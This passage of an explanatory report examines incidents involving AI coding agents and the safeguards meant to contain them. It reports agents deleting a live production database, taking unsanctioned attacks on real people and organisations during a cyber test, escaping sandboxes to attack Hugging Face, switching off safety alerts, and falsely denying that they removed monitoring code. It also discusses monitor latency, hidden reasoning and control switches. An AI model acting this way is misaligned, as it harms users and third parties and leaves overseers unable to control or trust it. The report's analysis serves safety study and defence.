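| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 at the end. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, while the number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to 65. Although people were commenting on more code, a growing majority of changes reached the shared code without a written human comment.

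Other organisations may not show the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The review rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors may account for much of it.

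The usual signs of trouble at He and colleagues' company hardly changed despite the reduced review. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

### What a flat revert rate can prove

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. If q is the share of changes that are faulty and d is the chance that a faulty change is noticed and undone, the expected revert rate is

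revert rate = q × d.

A flat rate can therefore mean that neither quantity changed, or that q rose while d fell. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of 1,000 changes are faulty and developers undo 60 per cent of the faulty ones. They undo 30 changes, a rate of 3 per cent, and 20 faulty changes remain. Later, 10 per cent of 3,100 changes are faulty and developers undo 30 per cent of those. The rate is still 3 per cent, but 217 faulty changes remain, nearly eleven times as many.

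Nobody measured d at this company. It may have fallen, because developers who haven't read a change may find it harder to trace a later failure to that change. Even if q and d had stayed the same, the number of remaining faults would have grown with the volume of code.

The flat revert rate is better evidence against a surge of obvious breakage, since reverts would probably have increased if AI-written code had often brought down services within days. He and colleagues also looked for follow-up repairs. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but can't rule out defects and maintenance problems that take longer to appear. For example, a change that removed the leading zeros from telephone numbers might not be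 reverted until someone tried to call the customers.

The merge rate is weaker evidence than the revert rate. He and colleagues point out that a stable approval rate is little indication of quality if reviewers have become more lenient or automated systems have replaced them.

### A cyber test with access to the live internet

Tests before release can also have a known number of runs, so readers can calculate how often incidents occur. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran seven models through a cyber security exercise 122 times. The agents were meant to attack only a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the models' full abilities.

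According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
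|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate is 8.2 per cent of runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity.

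The agents' beliefs explain only part of what happened. Errors in the set-up of some runs led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond that scope. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought the scenario was fictional.

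AISI also had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

These rates don't apply to the public products, because the test removed their classifiers and used only one kind of task. But the test shows that such behaviour can occur without any instruction to deceive, and that human caution stopped the worst attempts. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected malicious code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several attempts were only narrowly stopped, and plans an independent review with METR.

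### The PocketOS deletion

Case reports can't show how often incidents happen, but they can give details that statistics leave out. One of the best-documented incidents resembles the retailer's migration. It happened at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it a little over 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

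The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It assumed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the live database.

The agent deleted the volume without asking anyone or checking whether the two environments shared it. It had been given written rules against destructive actions, but nothing enforced them. The access token it used had much broader permissions than PocketOS realised, and the hosting company, Railway, carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume.

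When Crane wrote his account, the most recent backup he could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab later gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway had recovered the database, and PocketOS was running again with all its data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. The two accounts partly conflict on access tokens. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens did exist, but he conceded that the product hadn't made clear which one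 to choose.

Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, but some records still give the initial account. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" among the effects, whereas the AI Incident Database mentions the recovery. A researcher who counted permanent losses from such summaries alone could wrongly include this case.

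The case also shows that whether an action is irreversible can depend on who is trying to reverse it. For more than a day, neither the agent nor PocketOS could undo the deletion, and Crane didn't know whether anyone could. Railway had a copy all along, but PocketOS didn't know that when it let the agent work, so it could not have relied on it.

The account of the agent's mistaken belief is the least certain part of the story, because it comes from an explanation the agent wrote after Crane asked why it had deleted the data. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action whether or not the explanation describes what led to it. The record of commands is better evidence because it shows what the agent deleted and which checks it ran first.

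### Losses of files

According to a September 2026 post, an agent deleted 48,218 files through folder links. A folder link makes files stored in one place appear in another, so a program that empties the linked folder may delete the originals. If the post was accurate, the agent probably treated everything in the folder as safe to delete without checking where the links led. The post has since disappeared, so the number and the explanation are difficult to confirm.

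In the other case, Baude lost lecture notes but recovered them from Dropbox. As at PocketOS, the outcome depended on a surviving copy. The same error could have caused a brief inconvenience or a permanent loss, so the amount of damage is a poor measure of how badly an agent behaved.

### Monitoring code at OpenAI

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases that OpenAI reported in October 2026 from its own internal coding work. In one, on 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system and had been told not to send messages on the company's chat application. It took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team, instead of asking whether the instruction covered them.

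On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring component while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. The programmer could have discovered the removal by comparing the two versions of the code, without relying on the agent's report. The false denial resembles the false claims of complete reviews that Smyth and colleagues measured, although this is a single case.

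The Korea Times headline gives the impression that the agents had escaped their own supervision. An OpenAI researcher clarified that the tools were part of the code the agents were editing and weren't monitoring the agents themselves. The cases are therefore weaker evidence that agents try to avoid being watched. The changes could still have mattered, because the tools were meant to detect misbehaviour by AI models, and later incidents might go unnoticed without them.

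*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet for the agents' behavior. The company is investigating whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. It had also found several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. It listed no outside parties as affected.

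To help separate the two explanations, OpenAI could compare how often agents leave out monitoring components when they copy code with how often they leave out other components of similar size and complexity. Similar rates would suggest carelessness, while a much higher rate for monitoring would suggest something more specific. The published cases don't allow this comparison because they give neither the number of coding jobs nor the number of other omissions.

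In a more serious incident in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that they attacked more because of the scorer than out of any interest in Hugging Face itself.

### How failures become public

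These cases are likely to overrepresent sudden, dramatic losses. Outsiders hear of a failure only if someone notices it, connects it with an agent and decides to publish it, and a deleted database is more likely to pass all three steps than a migration that quietly damages telephone numbers. If agents caused 100 sudden losses and 900 gradual ones, and the public learned of 10 per cent of the sudden ones and 0.1 per cent of the gradual ones, there would be about ten reports of sudden losses and one of a gradual loss.

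People who publish incident reports also have an interest in how readers interpret them. Crane had contacted lawyers and was warning other customers about two suppliers. Abdelwahab was defending one of those suppliers and describing its newer products. When Anthropic announced auto mode, it described three internal incidents that the classifier had prevented. In one, a person had asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. These examples show that the classifier can stop a serious mistake, but a company promoting a safeguard has little reason to include mistakes that the safeguard missed.

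A self-reported account can still be true. AISI and OpenAI both disclosed failures that embarrassed them, and outsiders could hardly have learned the details otherwise. But the companies decide what to look for and how much to publish. A company with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one because it finds more, so counting public incidents would be a misleading way to compare the safety of companies' agents.

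People who agree on the sequence of events may still disagree about the cause. The PocketOS deletion would not have happened if the agent had asked first, if the token had been more limited or if Railway had delayed the request. Crane emphasises the two suppliers' failures, while Abdelwahab gives more weight to the agent's misunderstanding and the token's broad access. Each factor was necessary, so the evidence can't establish any one of them as the sole cause.

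In other cases, it is unclear what happened. For example, people still dispute what caused the deletion of a Swedish television edit. Investigators could answer many questions about what an agent did if they had a log of every command, stored where neither the agent nor its user could change it, but they would still have to decide who should have prevented it.

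## Engineering analysis: containment, undo and safety cases

Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants learn from incident reports, but they also study a system before it fails. They list what could go wrong, work out which safeguard would stop each fault, and write down what has to be true for that safeguard to work. The retailer's engineers could do the same before their agent has access to customer records.

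### Six safeguards for the migration

Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. The retailer's agent could have an account that reads the old database and writes to the new one but can't delete anything. This stops the agent from going beyond its task even when it acts on a false belief. But the engineers have to know what the account can do, and PocketOS didn't know how much its access token allowed. The limit also has to cover the programs the agent starts. If the undocumented copying tool logs in with an administrator's password from its own settings file, it can delete rows that the agent's account can't.

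Testing an agent's commands on an isolated copy of the database exposes destructive ones before they can damage live data. The copy has to resemble the live system in the ways relevant to the test. For example, if the copy contains ten invented customers and none has a telephone number with a leading zero, the test can't show that a migration drops leading zeros. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who used a staging copy to test an agent's changes. Staging worked well for behaviour the operator could observe directly, but the clearest failures were in less visible places, such as backups, audits, monitoring and automated recovery.

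The copy must also stay isolated, and long-running agents make this harder. Their persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An agent that stops after ten attempts gets out about 0.1 per cent of the time, and one that makes 10,000 attempts gets out about 63 per cent of the time. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (isolated environments) alone. It now believes that frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

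In a dry run, a program lists the changes it would make without making them. This catches commands aimed at the wrong database or at too many rows. If the engineer expects no deletions and the list contains two million, she can stop. She can rely on the list only if it matches what the real run would do and nothing relevant changes before that run. If the copying tool has no preview mode but supports database transactions, she could instead run it inside a transaction, a group of changes that she can cancel together. Cancelling would not recall an email that the tool had already sent.

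A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state, and rollback returns the system to that state. Together they limit the damage from errors that all other safeguards missed. They work only if the checkpoint is complete, survives the error and restores properly, and if someone notices the error in time. If the retailer deletes the old database, keeps backups for 30 days and first hears about a wrong telephone number on day 45, no backup with the right numbers is left. Restoring a backup onto a spare machine before the migration would have shown that the nightly backups had stopped.

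Requiring approval before an irreversible step gives a person a last chance to stop an action based on a mistaken belief. This works only if someone has marked the step as irreversible and the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. In the study Anthropic commissioned, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so an approval prompt alone offers little protection. The engineer could make a better decision if the prompt appeared only once, before the old database is shut down, and included the result of last night's test restore.

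An independent test, such as the field-by-field comparison, catches wrong results from commands that ran without an error message. The test must check the property that matters, be protected from edits by the agent, and run while the old database still exists. The agent's own review is no substitute, as *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) also points out.

Developers use some of these safeguards much more than others. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 63 per cent required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53 per cent restricted the agent's access. Fewer relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code (38 per cent) or logged or audited its actions (20 per cent). The most common safeguard, approval or warnings, depends on human attention, but 69 per cent of the developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep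 up with the code that agents generate.

Like repeated checks, several safeguards are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If a backup is stored on the same volume as the database, as PocketOS's ordinary backups were, one deletion can remove both.

### What rollback cannot reverse

Rollback restores data on systems that the engineers control, but it has no effect on anything that has already left those systems. If the migration emails two million customers telling them their accounts have closed, the retailer can only send a correction. A bank may return a mistaken payment, but only through a new transaction, which can fail if the recipient has spent the money. Leaked data is the worst case, because the retailer can replace a password but not a customer's home address, and it can't confirm that every copy is gone.

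Restoring a database can also cause new errors. If the engineer restores a noon checkpoint at three o'clock, she erases three hours of orders unless the system recorded them elsewhere. If the agent also paid 500 refunds in that time, the restored database has no record of them, so a second run may pay them again.

The standard protection against this is to give each refund a unique identifier and have the payment company reject any request that repeats one. Engineers can also hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue until the independent test passes. This gives them time to cancel a message or payment that they couldn't reverse once it was sent, but the customer has to wait longer for the refund.

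*Agentic AI needs an undo button*, an opinion article in The Business Times, proposes that companies decide how much autonomy to give their agents based on how recoverable the agents' actions are. Under this rule, the retailer's agent could fill the new database without supervision but would need permission to send an email. The rule is sensible, but someone has to judge correctly which actions are recoverable. They might not know, for example, that a program connected to the new database sends a welcome message to each customer added.

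### A hazard analysis of a generic AI developer

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind, and it examines agents that write code inside the companies that develop them. The team, which included researchers from the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, modelled a generic developer from laws, published research and public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They assumed that the company already had reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of agent-written code before it enters the codebase, and approval for commands outside a permitted list. They then looked for ways people could still become unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

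They used three methods from safety engineering that can find hazards even when every part works. They chose these over fault trees, which trace an accident to the failure of individual parts. They also decided against estimating probabilities, because there is no agreed way to break such a loss of control into measurable steps, and no catastrophic case has occurred.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding gaps in the description of a planned system. It produced about 50 findings. The public documents described a power to pause, restrict or reroute a model but didn't identify who held it. They also described rules that limit an agent's access but didn't identify who keeps those rules up to date. One named role could expand a model's deployment before an audit was complete, but no named role could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies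 may have people in these roles without disclosing it.

In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts map who can give which commands and what feedback they receive, then ask how each command could be unsafe, for instance because it comes too late. Mylius (2025) had already applied this method to frontier AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. In one of the new scenarios, every person and program does its job, but the design is too slow, and the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced harmful output. The warning may have arrived late, or the team may have recognised the danger at once and then lost time in the company's decision procedure.

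Monitoring at real companies had this weakness when the study appeared. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, but its review arrived about 30 minutes later. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* specifies that the delay ran from the end of the session. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. A warning could therefore arrive after a colleague had merged the code. If the retailer's agent ran one command every five seconds, it would finish all 400 in 33 minutes, and the review could come half an hour after that.

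The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to look for harm that builds up through ordinary variation in people's work. Carlucci and colleagues divided the company's work into six activities, such as generating code, merging it and setting policy. They traced how each activity affects the others and found four patterns.

When a reviewer receives the agent's code together with its explanation, the explanation shapes what she expects to find, so she tends to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. More time or care would not necessarily help, because she would still be reading the same explanation. The same thing may have happened to the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study, who saw a model's answer before they researched the question.

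Mistakes can also spread over months, because agents write code, tests and documentation that later agents read as examples of how the company works. Suppose an agent stores telephone numbers as integers, which drops leading zeros, and writes a test that expects an integer. The next agent follows the test and may write more like it. A later change that correctly restores the zeros would then fail the company's tests.

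Safeguards can also weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety, often for the same reasons. If four independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of errors, 1 error in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard's miss rate doubles to 20 per cent, 16 in 10,000 get through.

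The fourth pattern is more sudden. When the company installs a new model, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitor's settings still suit the old model.

All of these findings are hypotheses about real companies. FRAM is meant for observing work as people actually do it, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how it should be done. They say they haven't confirmed that the patterns occur, and they don't rank them by likelihood or severity. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, which would be wrong for an agent that had learned to evade them. Language models generated some of the candidate scenarios and patterns, so the list may leave out hazards that the models tend to omit.

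The researchers recommend that developers give auditors operating figures, such as the time from alarm to intervention and the number and age of permission exceptions. These figures can get steadily worse for a year while the written policy stays the same.

OpenAI has since made its monitoring faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. In November, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* described a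 central switch that stops a research task within 35 seconds of a decision by a person or the monitor to stop it. If the switch fails, it blocks all requests to frontier research models until it works again.

Even 35 seconds is too slow to stop some errors, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. A monitor with a fast off switch can interrupt an attack that takes hours, but only restricted permissions or a required approval can prevent the damage from a single destructive command.

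### Safety cases

The list of safeguards and assumptions for the migration could become part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* proposed them for advanced AI in 2024.

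The retailer's safety case might begin with the claim that the migration will not permanently lose customer data. Narrower claims would support it: the agent's account can't delete rows, the engineers can restore the old database within four hours, and nobody can shut that database down until the comparison passes. Each claim would need evidence, such as a list of the account's permissions or the record of a successful restore. A reader could then challenge a specific claim, for example by asking whether the copying tool uses the agent's account.

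A safety case applies only to the setting it describes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates this with RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp has an adequate safety case for code that humans write. When its chief executive wants to use a coding agent, the safety team has to look for new kinds of failure. These include mistakes by the agent and scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its users don't share. Even if the robots stay the same, the existing safety case is not enough, because it relied on knowing how human programmers go wrong.

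In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

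The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists technical guidelines, many of which concern what training rewards. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They should use versions of the model in training to attack its own sandbox, so that they find the gaps first. A live monitor should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before harm occurs. Developers should keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter.

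Under other guidelines reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of training should be accountable for the safety case and incident response, and their performance reviews should reflect this. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm in time, the run should stop. Developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so they can remove its influence. Naming who can stop a run addresses one of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found in the public documents.

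Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. If training penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing it down. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders never see the reasoning. Such monitoring has still become less dependable. OpenAI has found that it gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

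The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to the use of finished models inside or outside the company. The reviewers they describe all work for the developer, which loses time and money whenever they veto a run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wrote that he didn't know whether the measures would be enough, but that implementing them fully would be a great advance on current practice. The Insider reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. However, an approved safety case can still contain a weak argument.

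### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more demanding standard than a safety case, which can combine test results, expert judgement and engineering arguments. The paper calls for a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, and its framework needs three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. Shields in reinforcement learning apply the same idea to a small set of rules.

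For the migration, the specification could require that a correct, restorable copy of every customer record exists at all times. The world model would describe what each command does to the two databases and the backups. The verifier would reject the agent's plan if any sequence of events in the model left a customer record without such a copy.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that, where feasible, the world model should overestimate the possible effects, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. The engineers don't know what the copying tool does, so they could model it as a program that might delete every row it reads. The verifier would then reject any plan that runs the tool on the live database without a tested backup. This protects the customers whether or not the tool deletes anything. But if the engineers treat every unfamiliar command as capable of anything, the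 verifier will reject nearly every plan.

An obvious objection is that nobody can validate the world model. If the guarantee limits the probability of harm to ε when the model covers what really happens, and there is a probability δ that it doesn't, then all one can conclude is

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1 per cent, the limit is 1.0001 per cent, almost all of it from doubt about the model. For example, a proof that assumes nightly backups are working doesn't apply if they stopped a month ago. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviewed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, because errors can also enter through the observations, the memory, or the evaluation or execution of plans.

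Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model need not describe the whole world. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. This is a good answer for the migration's narrow specification, because engineers can list the places where customer records exist and test each backup. It helps much less if the specification requires every refund and legal notice to reach the right person for years, because the model would then have to cover customers, banks and postal services. But a narrow specification may leave out the harm that matters.

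Some later work tries to learn the model and measure its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a simplified model that a verifier can analyse. It cites research in which the error from this simplification can be measured. Measuring the error is much better than relying on an unexamined assumption, but the paper sets out a vision and doesn't report a working system for open-ended tasks. A measurement made under familiar conditions may also be wrong after a distributional shift.

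### Whether the safeguards lower incident rates

Independent evidence that any of these safeguards reduces incidents is hard to find. Most available figures come from the companies that built the safeguards.

OpenAI replayed recorded activity from the agents that attacked Hugging Face through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to intervene, but OpenAI had strengthened the monitoring after this incident, so catching the same behaviour again was a fairly easy test. A new case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitor flagged it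 within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, one success doesn't show how many similar events the monitor misses.

OpenAI also found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the set-up used for ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Because the comparison changed the whole set-up at once, it can't show which part caused the drop.

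Outside evaluators may soon add to this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company assessing, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. The arrangement is voluntary, and Mowshowitz points out that it gives the evaluators less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

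A direct test would assign a safeguard to a random half of similar tasks and compare the number of incidents in each half. Because serious incidents are rare, researchers would need about 47,000 tasks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a safeguard halves the rate from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 2,000. The retailer will never run that many migrations, but a large AI company could probably run the test with its own coding agents. To keep the experiment ethical, the company could vary only the extra safeguards and keep backups and restricted permissions in both groups.
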